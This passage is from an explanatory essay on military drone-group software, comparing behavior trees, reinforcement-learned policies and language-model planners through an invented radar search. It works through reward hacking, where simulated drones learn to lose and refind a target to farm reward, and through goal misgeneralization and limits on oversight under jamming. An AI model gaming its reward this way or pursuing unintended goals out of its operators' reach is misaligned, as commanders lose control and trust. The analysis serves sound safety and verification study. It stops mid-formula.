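# Behavior trees, learned policies and language-model planners in military drone groups: misaligned goals and verifiability

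## How decisions are divided in a group of drones

A military drone group is a set of uncrewed vehicles that share a task and that one person, or a small team, directs through common software. Officials and journalists often call such a group a swarm, though most systems do less than the word suggests. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence institute, instead calls what is possible today "Single Operator, Multi-Platform". One person tasks many vehicles, which can do a little on their own, such as changing route when they meet jamming. According to the commentary, swarms in the stricter sense, drones that react together to new situations without instructions, had not fought on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that Ukraine already uses swarm systems, and that software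 from one company, Swarmer, has supported more than 100,000 combat missions there since April 2024. They develop such systems themselves, so this is a vendor's count. The software they describe helps work out which drone is best placed to continue, while a human confirms the target. This is close to RUSI's looser category, so the two accounts differ mostly in what they call a swarm.

Armies want one operator to control many drones because they are short of people. Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its frontline units in 2025, and those units use one operator per drone. According to Defense One (2026), American commanders cannot spare the troops to do the same. RUSI cites a 2007 study that predicted nobody could reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy; the figure today is about 100. When one person is in charge of 100 drones, software picks each drone's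 next move.

### Three layers

The lowest layer is flight control, the software that keeps each drone stable and on course. The mission layer above it decides which drone does what next. At the top, a human commander sets the task and its limits, and can change both while the radio link lasts.

Industry calls the two software layers "platform autonomy" (flight, navigation, takeoff and landing, fault detection) and "mission autonomy" (tactical decisions and coordination with other systems) (Hunter, 2024, *Shield AI Looks To Unleash Its Hivemind Autonomy Software On Multiple Platforms*). Christian Gutierrez, who runs engineering for the Hivemind software at the American company Shield AI, likened mission autonomy to a blend of a mission planner and a pilot in comments to Hunter.

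The U.S. Air Force has built the same split into its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly beside crewed fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* calls the human fighter pilots "quarterbacks" who give the basic direction, while the mission software works out how to follow it. A government standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, defines the interface between mission software and flight software so that a buyer can replace one and keep the other. The Air Force tested such a swap in flight on February 24, 2026. A jet flew a set of tests under Shield AI's mission software, switched to a rival program from Anduril, the jet's maker, and repeated the tests before landing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. The Air Force has since contracted six companies for mission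 software and is paying three of them to compete in the first of two six-month phases, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027.

The division between the layers varies from system to system. Shield AI's software once worked close to the stick controls of the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against crewed fighters. Gutierrez says the company now concentrates on the layer above, but its software there still orders banks and climbs, while other mission software only assigns tasks such as "search this strip". The location of the mission layer also varies. In a 2006 experiment at MIT that RUSI recounts, a computer on the ground fed data to a small number of drones. A group that depends on a ground computer for its decisions loses its mission layer if it loses its radio link.

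Unintended goals are mainly a problem of this middle layer. Engineers can specify a flight controller's narrow job in numbers, such as an altitude to hold, and a commander can explain an order and answer for it. The mission layer has to turn a short order into many choices that the order doesn't mention. Han, Quan and colleagues (2026) set these choices out formally in *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch*, a survey mainly of civil fleets: who takes which task, by what route, on what schedule, with what share of energy and radio capacity, and in cooperation with whom. They write *x*<sub>ij</sub> = 1 if drone *i* takes task *j*, and 0 otherwise. The software then looks for the combination with the lowest weighted sum of mission time, energy, delay, risk, communication and lost privacy, minus the quality of the service. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the software can solve the problem correctly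 and still produce a fleet that is timid because risk is weighted too heavily, or reckless because it is weighted too lightly.

### Three designs for the mission layer

A behavior tree consists of conditions and actions that engineers write by hand. A program reads the tree in a fixed order many times a second to choose the next action. A play is similar, but it is a group behavior, written in advance, that drones may start or stop only under stated conditions. AFRL, the U.S. Air Force's research laboratory, used plays in Golden Horde, a program for bombs that coordinate after release. The bombs could choose only from an approved list of plays, and only within rules that a mission planner had loaded. With either method, an engineer who objects to a decision can look for the written rule that produced it.

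A learned policy, here usually a neural network, maps what a drone observes to what it does, and contains no such rule. A training program develops the policy by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. Engineers can train several policies together so that each learns to act alongside the others. *UAVs Meet Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of autonomous drones, lists coordination, efficient coverage of an area, and shared information as benefits of this approach for a swarm.

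A language-model planner turns an order in ordinary words into tasks for the drones. In January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "orchestrator" that translates a commander's voice, text or touch into machine instructions (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group is one of the sponsors, asked for plain language covering "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in place of menus. On November 19 the department announced that the program had advanced, and Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) adds that results will become public when the challenge ends. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes an orchestrator built on a model called Fury. The model writes a plan, submits it for approval before the mission starts, and gives each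 vehicle its task without altering the vehicle's flight software. It then adjusts the plan as the situation changes, when the commander may be busy or out of reach.

Most real systems mix these designs. In *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026), a language model writes a behavior tree from a spoken or typed command, and an ordinary program then checks the tree against a list of permitted actions. *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a design for robots that inspect ship hulls, in which a language model interprets the order and a behavior tree runs the mission, although the tree layer was still in development. *UAVs Meet Agentic AI* proposes using a behavior tree to combine separately learned skills. Gutierrez mentions both reinforcement learning and a "task and behavior model" in the same product.

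So a buyer learns more from knowing which part of a system chooses the group's next action than from hearing that it "uses a language model" or "uses behavior trees". In CommandSwarm, the language model writes a behavior tree, and once the checker has passed it, the tree chooses the actions. In the Fury orchestrator, the language model keeps choosing them throughout the mission.

### Six drones and a radar

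In a hypothetical mission that illustrates the differences, a commander sends six drones to search an area for a radar transmitter and report its position. The order forbids the drones to cross a boundary line along the far edge of the area and requires each one to head home when its battery falls to 20 percent. Every drone carries a copy of the mission software, which has divided the area into six strips and assigned one to each drone. Midway through the search, drone 4 crashes. A few minutes later an enemy jams the radio link to the commander. The five remaining drones can still pass short messages to one another at close range.

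Drones have already flown in much this way. In February 2019, six Tigershark drones flew over the Arizona desert with software from CODE, a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to DARPA (2019), they carried out their objectives with communications offline and GPS unavailable. As many as 14 simulated aircraft flew with them, against simulated targets and threats. Before CODE, a drone that lost its link went back to its last programmed mission. With CODE, the drones shared information and adapted as a team to unexpected threats. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) says that in an earlier test the aircraft started under a commander's supervision and then, with communications degraded or gone, pursued the plan "without live human direction". Both accounts come from the agency that ran the demonstrations, but they show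 that a group can carry on alone, though it is harder to show that it carries on as its commander would have wished.

In the invented mission, the software now faces several choices that the order does not settle:

- Strip 4 has no searcher. In the notation of Han and colleagues, every *x*<sub>i4</sub> is now 0. The neighbor with the most battery could take the strip, or all five drones could widen their own strips and search each one less closely.
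- Drone 2 picks up a faint signal with its battery at 24 percent. It can spend the last four points on a closer look, or pass the lead to drone 3, which would then have to leave its own strip unfinished.
- The best angle on that signal lies across the boundary line.
- A report needs a working radio, so one drone may have to fly clear of the jamming to deliver it. If it leaves early it carries a rough position, and if it leaves late it carries a better one and may not get out.
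- The jammer is itself a powerful radio transmitter, though not the one the commander asked about.

The group could also simply go home. Nothing in the order forbids it.

### Failing, and succeeding at the wrong thing

A mission like this can go wrong in two ways. In the first, the controller is set up for the right task but fails to carry it out. For example, the drones might search strip 4 twice and miss strip 5, or drone 2 might run out of battery. Golden Horde's first flight test, in December 2020, failed this way. After release, two bombs connected by radio, correctly determined that a GPS jammer was not the most important target, and identified the two targets that were. But somebody had loaded the wrong software, so the new target locations never passed from the mission layer to the navigation system below it, and the bombs came down on a fail-safe location.

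The second way to fail is to pursue the wrong goal competently. Suppose the five drones divide the orphaned strip neatly, stay behind the line, get home with charge to spare and deliver a precise position, but it is the jammer's position instead of the radar's. If their receivers could not tell a jammer from a radar, this is still plain failure, and better receivers would fix it. But the mission layer may have been built or trained in a way that made it steer toward the strongest signal in the area, in which case better receivers would help the drones find the jammer sooner. For most of the flight nobody could have noticed this, because the radar's signal was the strongest until the jamming began.

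More skill and better information help a controller that is failing but make matters worse when a controller is competently pursuing the wrong outcome, which gives a rough test for telling the two apart. Fink and Westlake come close to this distinction when they write that a system which navigates perfectly but strikes the wrong target is an operational failure. Their remedy is to check intelligence better before the mission, which helps with bad information but not with a wrong aim.

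While the link holds, either kind of error may do little harm, because a commander who sees five drones converging on the jammer can call them off. Donovan asked that the human always clearly understand what the system is doing and why, and jamming prevents that. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose Air Force unit develops tactics for the new jets, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he wants to question a language model after a flight about what the autonomy did and why. Such a debrief, if engineers can make it work, would improve the next mission but could not stop an error during the current one.

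When nobody can intervene, the commander's confidence has to rest on work done before takeoff or on safeguards on board the drones. Gutierrez asked Hunter how, with no communications, you make sure the software is still doing what you wanted. Shield AI was then working on an onboard "arbitrator" to keep the aircraft within the bounds of its mission. The work before takeoff is verification, which means proving, or testing well enough, that stated properties hold. Verification can be more or less thorough, and it covers only the properties that somebody thought to state. *BehaVerify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking behavior trees, describes a recreated drone tree in which an earlier low-battery event could mask a critical one, so that the drone failed to land. An earlier tool had not flagged the fault because its users had not set it to check the battery.

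The flight that found the jammer would pass a check of both limits in the order, because no drone crossed the line and none kept flying below 20 percent. Proof that a group respects its limits is valuable when the radio is dead, but it does not show what outcome the group is steering toward within them. Armies also consider more than proofs when they buy mission software. Under the new Air Force contracts, operator feedback and combat performance help determine how much each supplier earns. This raises the questions of which of the three designs could hold a misaligned goal (roughly, an outcome that the software steers toward but its operators never intended) and whether military competition favors the designs that are hardest to verify.

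## Scripted behavior trees

Behavior trees began in computer games. Programmers wanted to add reactions one at a time, such as making a character drop its patrol and take cover when a player appears, without rewriting the rest of its behavior. *Behavior Trees in Action* (2020) gives *Halo* as a well-known example and says that ROS, the main open-source platform for robot software, later made trees the main way to customize its navigation system. In *Behavior Trees for UAV Mission Management* (2013), Klöckner, of the German Aerospace Center, took up Petter Ögren's 2012 proposal to use them for uncrewed aircraft. He put the tree in the mission layer, above the autopilot and guidance software. He expected more autonomy to eventually let one operator look after several aircraft.

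### How a tree picks an action

A program runs the tree by sending a signal, called a tick, from the root down into the branches at a fixed rate, often about ten times a second. According to the standard textbook, *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017), every node that receives a tick immediately returns success, failure, or running (still working) to the node above it.

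The nodes at the ends of the branches are conditions and actions. A condition tests a fact, such as whether the battery is low, and returns "success" or "failure". An action makes the drone do something. It returns "running" while the drone is doing it, "success" when the drone has finished, and "failure" if the drone can't.

The nodes in between determine where the tick goes next. A sequence ticks its children in order and stops at the first one that returns failure or running. It succeeds only if all of them succeed, like a logical AND. A selector, or fallback, also ticks its children in order but stops at the first one that returns success or running. It fails only if all of them fail, like a logical OR. Two other types are rarer. A parallel node ticks all its children and succeeds once a chosen number succeed. A decorator alters the result of a single child, for example by inverting it.

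Nodes share information through a blackboard, a store of values that any node in the tree can read or change. *BehaVerify* models the blackboard separately from the environment, which the tree doesn't control, and assumes the environment changes only between ticks.

In the invented search for a radar, each of the six drones could carry this tree:

```
Selector
  1. Sequence
       Condition: close to the boundary line?
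       Action:    turn back
  2. Sequence
       Condition: battery at 20 percent or below?
       Action:    fly home
  3. Sequence
       Condition: radar position known?
       Action:    send it to the commander
  4. Sequence
       Condition: unfinished strip next door with no other searcher?
       Condition: more charge than the drone on its far side?
       Action:    search that strip
  5. Action:      search own strip
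```

Each drone regularly broadcasts its strip and battery level, and the others list these on their blackboards. If a drone broadcasts nothing for three seconds, the others delete its entry. The table shows one tick of drone 3's tree before drone 4 crashes and one tick after the three seconds have passed.

| Node | Tick before the crash | Tick after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the boundary line? | failure | failure |
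| Battery at 20 percent or below? | failure (61 percent) | failure (61 percent) |
| Radar position known? | failure | failure |
| Unfinished strip next door with no other searcher? | failure | success (strip 4) |
| More charge than the drone on its far side? | not ticked | success (drone 5 has 54 percent) |
| Search that strip | not ticked | running |
| Search own strip | running | not ticked |

In the earlier tick, branches 1 to 4 all fail at their first condition, so the selector reaches branch 5 and drone 3 continues with its own strip. In the later tick, branch 4 returns running, so the selector stops there and drone 3 leaves for strip 4 without an order. Drone 5 runs the same tree but stays where it is because it has less charge than drone 3.

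Drone 3 abandons strip 3 half-searched because branch 4 is above branch 5 in the tree. Whoever wrote the tree decided this before takeoff, and the commander's order doesn't specify whether it is the right choice.

The selector stops an action by no longer ticking it, which can leave the system in the wrong state. In Klöckner's simulation, an aircraft took off and then switched to following waypoints, but the autopilot kept it climbing because there was no routine to end the takeoff properly. Klöckner added routines that run whenever an action starts or stops, and the aircraft then leveled off.

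Restarting from the root at every tick lets a drone respond quickly to changes, but it may also make the drone repeat steps it has already finished. Engineers can avoid this by using nodes with memory, which skip finished children, but the drone is then slower to detect changes. Such nodes caused the masked battery warning in the drone tree that *BehaVerify* recreated. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) reports that, of the two most popular software libraries, BehaviorTree.CPP gives nodes memory by default and PyTrees does not. The same tree diagram can therefore produce different behavior in each library.

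### State machines and planners

The older way to script a robot is a finite-state machine, which lists the states a robot can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. If the robot must be able to switch from any of *n* states to any other, somebody has to write and maintain *n*(*n* − 1) transitions. With one state for each of the five branches above, that is 20 transitions, and a sixth state would raise it to 30. Adding a branch to a tree takes one new connection. Colledanchise and Ögren compare a transition to the "Goto" command of early programming languages, which sends a program elsewhere without returning. A tick is more like a function call, because control always comes back to the node above.

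State machines and behavior trees can give a drone the same behavior, but they differ in how easily people can write and check the logic. In a state machine, the programmer must rule out conflicts in advance between transitions that could become possible at once from the same state, whereas in a tree the order of the branches settles them.

A planner takes the current situation, the desired result and the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that produces that result. Klöckner notes that behavior trees do not plan ahead. A planner could calculate before drone 3 sets off whether 61 percent is enough to search strip 4, finish strip 3 and get home. The tree sends the drone without making this calculation, and the drone turns for home when it gets down to 20 percent, wherever it is.

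Behavior trees can respond faster than planners that look ahead. *MATE-BT* (Lee, Gi and colleagues, 2026) compared its tree-based system with a planner that replans for the whole team after each change. The two were about equally fast with up to ten simulated robots. With 30 robots and 120 fires to put out, the trees responded in about 0.13 seconds and the planner in about 2.8. A 2.8-second delay hardly matters in an hour-long search, so speed is a good reason to prefer trees only when a group is large or events move fast.

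Some systems combine handwritten actions with automatic planning. In MATE-BT, engineers write a library of actions, listing the conditions each requires and the result it produces. A robot then works backward from the result it needs and builds part of its tree during the mission. If a fire blocks the way to a victim, for example, the robot can add a step to put it out. The robot may therefore assemble sequences that no engineer wrote, although engineers wrote every action in them. Most trees are still entirely handmade. Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 robotics practitioners for *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* and found that two-thirds had never used an algorithm to generate or modify a tree.

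### From one drone to a group

Behavior trees have no built-in way for robots to communicate. Filippone and colleagues point out that programmers have to write the messaging into the actions. A diagram of the tree therefore shows little of how a group coordinates.

Lee and colleagues, whose work drew partly on a Korean defense research program, combine messages, blackboards and auctions. Every robot carries a tree for its own work, and any robot able to lead also carries a copy of a team tree. All of them broadcast a signal five times a second to show that they are still running. The highest-ranked robot still broadcasting leads the team and assigns kinds of work, such as rescue or firefighting, based on how important each task is and how well each robot suits it. The robots then decide among themselves which one takes each victim or fire, usually by auction. Each robot bids on the targets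 it is best placed to reach, and they exchange messages until they agree on the winners.

This worked well when robots failed. In 20 simulated runs, one robot broke down, followed by the leader. The next robot in line took over about 2.5 seconds later, and the team finished every time, but it took 28 to 45 percent longer than a team with no losses. Four wheeled robots repeated the exercise indoors.

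A central program can also run the auction. In *Reactive Multi-agent Coordination using Auction-based Task Allocation and Behavior Trees* (2023), each robot works out its own bids, and one program collects them and assigns the work. This is simpler, but the group can't reassign tasks if jamming cuts it off from that program. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a search-and-rescue design, without behavior trees, in which each group of drones has its own copy of a shared task board. The copies may differ for a while, then match again as messages get through. If the network splits, each part elects its own leader.

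In the radar search, such a split could lead both halves of the group to send a drone to strip 4. Each half would also count the other half's drones as lost and start searching their strips.

The method of assigning targets matters as much as the tree, so the trees alone are not enough to predict how a group will perform. Lee and colleagues tested four methods with the same trees. One of them, which lets robots form coalitions, put out large fires in 60 seconds, while the others took about 86. But when small fires came in batches, it was the slowest of the four, and its robots drove more than twice as far as those using any other method.

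Zgurovsky, Zaychenko and colleagues, in *A hybrid approach based on swarm intelligence and behavior trees*, simulated a reconnaissance mission much like the radar search, with a strip for each drone. They used a separate optimization program to divide the area and to plan any second pass after a loss, because they found that trees alone coordinate a group poorly. Over ten runs, the drones completed an average of 9.6 of 10 zones and lost an average of 1.2 drones. In a simulated attack, drones that used only trees headed straight for the target and began sooner than those using the hybrid. They write that the hybrid drones surrounded the target more evenly, but they give a spacing figure only for the drones that used trees alone.

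### Group behavior that nobody wrote

A group of drones can do something that none of their rules describe, even when every drone follows its rules. John Sauter of the American company SoarTech gives an example in SPIE's undated article *Swarm Engineering*. Simulated wolves follow two rules: move toward the moose, and move away from other wolves. As they close in, they form a ring around the moose, though neither rule mentions a ring. Engineers would like to produce useful results like this on demand, but according to the article, there is no reliable way to guarantee what the whole swarm will do by directing individual drones.

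The six-drone tree can also make two drones repeatedly take over from each other. Suppose that drones 3 and 5 have 61 and 60 percent charge when drone 4 crashes. Drone 3 sets off quickly for strip 4, uses two percentage points of charge on the way and falls below drone 5, which has been flying slowly. The second condition in branch 4 now fails for drone 3, which turns back, and succeeds for drone 5, which sets off and soon falls below drone 3. The two could go on swapping until one of them has to go home, with strip 4 barely searched.

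Both trees run correctly at every tick, and a test with one drone would show no fault. An engineer who noticed the problem could let each drone keep any strip it claims, but a drone might then keep a strip it should give up.

### Two military systems

AVACORE is mission software from AeroVironment, an American maker of small military drones. According to a datasheet from AeroVironment (2024), behavior trees define its missions, for one vehicle or a team, and users can load them at run time. This is convenient for a unit whose task changes from day to day, but checking one tree does not verify the next one loaded.

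AVACORE also accepts plug-ins for finding targets, planning routes and coordinating a team, and it supports AI models from other companies. A tree could therefore contain a readable condition, such as "target found?", that a neural network evaluates. The datasheet is sales material and reports no test results, so it is evidence of how AeroVironment designed the product but not of how well it works.

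The U.S. Air Force's Golden Horde program took a related approach, using an approved list of plays. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) calls this play calling. Its *Golden Horde Colosseum* compares the approach to football, where every player knows what to do in a play and what the others will do. Before launch, people select the targets or groups of targets that the weapons may attack. The rules they load also specify what should happen if no acceptable option turns up. This is scripted group logic, but AFRL does not describe it as a behavior tree.

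In the first test, an F-16 released two modified Small Diameter Bombs. The weapons made a scripted group decision in flight but did not carry it out because they had the wrong software load. The approved list worked as intended by limiting what the weapons could choose, and the fault came after that choice.

AFRL planned two more flights in early 2021, with up to four bombs, and did not intend to field the technology on that bomb. In a later fact sheet, AFRL calls the flight campaign a success but does not give results for each flight. It also says that the program is moving to a mostly digital test environment.

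### Cases the author did not foresee

A tree can respond only to what its conditions test. When drone 2 picks up a faint signal with its battery at 24 percent, none of the conditions in the example tree apply, so the tick reaches branch 5 and the drone keeps flying along its strip. The tree doesn't stop or report a problem, because the last branch always gives the drone something to do. Lee and colleagues assume that the mission's written phases remain valid throughout, so their good results with lost robots and new fires concern changes they had prepared for.

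Preparing for more changes soon becomes a lot of work. The tree above has five yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in up to 32 ways. Adding one condition each for a jammed link, a faint signal and a second transmitter raises the maximum to 256. The tree will produce some action in every case, but its author is unlikely to have thought about all of them. Some practitioners surveyed by Ghzouli and colleagues complained that detailed trees grow to an unmanageable number of nodes. One also found that someone working deep in one part of a large tree still has to watch for conditions in distant parts.

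Priorities that look sensible separately can also combine badly. Suppose a drone locates the radar just as its battery reaches 20 percent. Branch 2 returns running until the drone gets home, so the selector never reaches branch 3, and the drone doesn't send the radar's position even after it has flown clear of the jamming. Moving branch 3 above branch 2 may be worse. If the send action returns running while it waits for a link, the drone will wait until its battery is flat.

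The send action might instead return failure when the link is jammed. But the selector can't distinguish this failure from the one branch 3 returns when the drone hasn't found the radar, so it moves on and the drone resumes searching for a radar it has already found. Filippone and colleagues describe the same flaw in a tree for a robot with a failed thruster. If the recovery action fails, the robot continues its mission as though the thruster were working.

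Defenders of behavior trees can reply that all these faults are visible in the tree and that an engineer can fix them one at a time. A parallel node, for example, would let a drone fly home and send its report at the same time. In the survey, 79 percent of users said that trees make a robot's decision logic easier to read and understand, and only 3 percent disagreed. Fewer, 48 percent, thought that trees scale well to large projects, and 19 percent did not. These are the opinions of people who work with trees, and they don't show whether those people can spot mistakes in them. Readability is still an advantage, and because a program can also read a tree and reject it, Majeed and Majid could let a language model write one.

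I think the claim that trees are modular needs qualifying. Klöckner writes that a change to one branch has only a local effect. This is true of the code, but not always of the drone's behavior. Suppose an engineer wants drone 3 to finish its own strip before it helps with strip 4, so they swap branches 4 and 5. The drone finishes its own strip first, but from then on "search own strip" returns success at every tick, the selector stops there, and no drone ever searches strip 4. The engineer has to add a condition that checks whether the drone's own strip is unfinished. The mistake is easy to miss in a drawing of the tree, but an engineer can find it by tracing the ticks, and a model checker can do this automatically.

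## Policies learned by reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward rather than the conditions they would write for a behavior tree. Simulated drones then try actions many thousands of times, and a training program shifts their policy toward the actions that scored well. Engineers influence the finished policy through the reward, the simulator and the information they give the drones.

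### The problem in symbols

The usual mathematical description of a cooperating team is a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by a list of parts, which the radar search can illustrate:

- The **agents** are the drones, numbered *i* = 1 to *n*. Here *n* is 6.
- A **state** *s* is the whole truth at one moment: every drone's position and charge, the radar's location, and whether the jammer is on.
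- Each drone has a set of **actions** *A*<sub>i</sub>, such as "search own strip" or "fly home". A **joint action** **a** = (*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>6</sub>) contains one simultaneous choice per drone.
- The **transition function** *T*(*s*, **a**, *s*′) is the probability that joint action **a** turns state *s* into state *s*′. Wind and crashes enter here.
- An **observation** *o*<sub>i</sub> is the part of the state that drone *i* can detect, perhaps with errors. An observation function *O* gives the probability of each set of observations.
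- The **reward** *R*(*s*, **a**) is one number per step, which the whole team shares.
- The **horizon** *H* is the number of steps, and the **discount factor** *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

No drone knows *s*. Each has only its history *h*<sub>i</sub>, the observations it has received and the actions it has taken. Its policy *π*<sub>i</sub> turns that history into an action. Training looks for the six policies that together give the largest expected discounted return,

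E[*R*<sub>0</sub> + *γR*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*R*<sub>2</sub> + …],

where *R*<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step *t* and E is the average over everything left to chance. If *γ* is 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as the same reward now.

The history matters because two situations can look the same to a drone but call for different actions. If drone 3 hears nothing from drone 4, the right action depends on whether the silence has lasted a second or a minute. Amato warns that a policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one with a memory.

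No computer can try every policy. Suppose each drone has five actions, receives one of two observations at each step, and flies for ten steps. By Amato's way of counting, a single drone then has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible histories and 5<sup>1,024</sup> possible policies. Six drones have 5<sup>6,144</sup> possible combinations of policies, a number with about 4,300 digits. Training programs therefore start with a neural network that acts more or less at random and improve it in small steps. The final policy is one that scored well, but normally nobody can say how far it is from the best one.

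A common method, proximal policy optimization, uses two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts the return from the current situation. If the critic predicted 4 and the drones earned 9, the program makes the actor a little more likely to repeat those actions in similar situations, or less likely if they earned 1. The method also limits how far the actor can change in one update, so that a lucky batch of missions doesn't ruin a good policy.

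### Training together, acting apart

Under jamming, drone 3 may not receive drone 6's detections. In a simulator, however, the training program has access to all the information. Centralized training for decentralized execution uses this information to train drones that can operate without it. In a typical version, the critic receives the full state, including the radar's true position, while each actor receives only what its own drone would observe. Engineers discard the critic after training and load the actors onto the drones. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers typically assume that a simulator supplies the central information, so the quality of the simulator limits how well the method works.

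Engineers could instead train one policy to command all six drones. If each drone has five possible actions, the policy would choose among 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 joint actions at every step, and it would need a working link to every drone. Engineers could also let each drone learn separately, but each would then have to learn while the other five keep changing their behavior.

Engineers often train a single actor and copy it to every aircraft. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with small quadrotors in *LEARN*. The copies can behave differently because each drone observes something different, but they share every flaw. If one drone mistakes a jammer for a radar, its five teammates are likely to do the same, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

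### Credit and blame within a team

When one drone finds the radar, the shared reward goes up by the same amount for another that may have been flying in circles. Training over many missions can still correct the circling, but this is slow in a large team. Researchers call the difficulty of determining how much each drone contributed the credit assignment problem.

Rewarding each drone separately is easy, but the drones may then pursue conflicting goals. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) saw this in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* with pairs of simulated fighters, which also left the formation uncovered. When they switched to a reward that adds up the positions of both aircraft, the two began to support each other. The test was informal, not a controlled experiment, and other researchers have had good results with individual rewards.

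Another approach keeps the shared reward but divides the estimated value of a joint action among the drones. In the simplest version, the team's value is the sum of one number per drone, *Q* = *Q*<sub>1</sub> + … + *Q*<sub>n</sub>. Each drone can then maximize its own number without talking to the others, and the team's total is as large as possible too. But a sum can't represent some ordinary situations. Suppose drones 3 and 5 see the same things, and strip 4 needs exactly one of them. The value should be 10 if one goes and the other stays, and 0 if both go or both stay. Adding the two good cases gives

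[*Q*<sub>3</sub>(go) + *Q*<sub>5</sub>(stay)] + [*Q*<sub>3</sub>(stay) + *Q*<sub>5</sub>(go)] = 20.

The two bad cases contain the same four numbers, so they must also add up to 20. They should add up to 0, so no choice of numbers works. More recent methods combine the individual values more flexibly. Another family of methods, which includes COMA, estimates how the team would have done if one drone had acted differently and the rest had not, and credits that drone with the difference.

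### Practice against earlier copies

A team that will face an enemy needs opponents to train against. The formal model is then a game in which each side has its own reward. In self-play, the opponents are copies of the policy being trained.

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University trained a policy for a simulated dogfighting contest by having it fight earlier versions of itself. The training program stored these versions and used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, to match the newest version against strong opponents more often than weak ones. Once the newest version won often enough, the program added a frozen copy of it to the store and continued training. The opponents therefore improved along with the learner, and nobody had to write an expert opponent.

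*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) adds a final training stage called league play, in which each opponent follows a policy drawn at random from several trained earlier. In one-on-one combat between simulated F-16s, the policy from this stage won 64 percent of its fights against its predecessor and lost 15 percent.

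Training opponents should vary because a policy that always meets the same opponent can simply learn that opponent's habits. Dantas and colleagues list this as a weakness of their work, since their opponents followed fixed rules. Self-play reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a tactic that no stored copy tried is as new to the finished policy as it would be to a script.

### A reward that favors losing the radar

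Suppose engineers train the six drones with a simple reward of plus 10 for each detection of the radar and minus 0.1 for each minute of the mission. This seems to match what the commander wants, which is to find the radar quickly. A group that detects it once and gets home after 10 minutes scores 10 − 1 = 9.

A group can also lose the signal and find it again. If it does so every 2 minutes for half an hour, it makes 15 detections and scores 150 − 3 = 147. If the drones turn away from the radar for just a moment during training, they can score another detection, and the program will reinforce this behavior from then on.

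The learning has worked correctly here. A planner that examined every possible flight would choose the same loop, and so would a person who cared only about the score. Longer training or better receivers would make the group lose and find the radar faster. The fault is in the reward that people wrote, and the ranking changes when they rewrite it:

| What the group does | +10 per detection, −0.1 per minute | +10 per detection, −6 per minute | +10 for the first detection only, −0.1 per minute |
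|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the radar once, home after 10 minutes | 9 | −50 | 9 |
| Loses and refinds it for 30 minutes | 147 | −30 | 7 |
| Never takes off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A heavier time penalty does not fix the problem. Each two-minute loop earns 10 points, so looping remains worthwhile until the penalty exceeds 5 points a minute, and at that level the group does best by staying on the ground. Discounting doesn't help much either. Even if each minute of delay cut the value of a reward by 10 percent, the loop would score about 40 and the proper search about 7.5, assuming the first detection came after two minutes in both cases.

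Counting only the first detection gives the proper search the highest score. Subtracting 10 points whenever the group loses the signal also works, because the loop then has 15 gains and 14 losses and again scores 7. In general, when a reward is based on the change in some quantity, gains and losses cancel over a round trip. Selmonaj and colleagues use such a reward in training aircraft to keep their distance from opponents.

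The repaired reward still has gaps. The commander asked for a position report, but a group that detects the radar and flies home without sending anything scores 9. If the simulator counts any strong transmitter as a detection, finding the jammer also scores 9. Behavior trees can have gaps too, but an engineer can find the faulty branch by reading the tree. Engineers who train a policy see only odd behavior and have to work back from it to the line in the reward that encouraged it. A policy can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right, which is called goal misgeneralization.

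Rewards like this are tempting because a score given only at the end of a mission provides the training program with very little information. Developers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues write that it is "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended". They preferred a curriculum, a series of easier tasks that gradually turns into the real one.

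Any program that maximizes a written score can run into the same trouble, including one that tunes a behavior tree. Giacomossi, Dias and colleagues, in *Cooperative and Decentralized Decision-Making for Loyal Wingman UAVs*, wrote a tree for ten simulated drones that protect a lead aircraft and an area on the ground. They then let an optimizer adjust two of its distances to maximize

*E*<sup>2</sup> + 10*t* − 1,000*L*,

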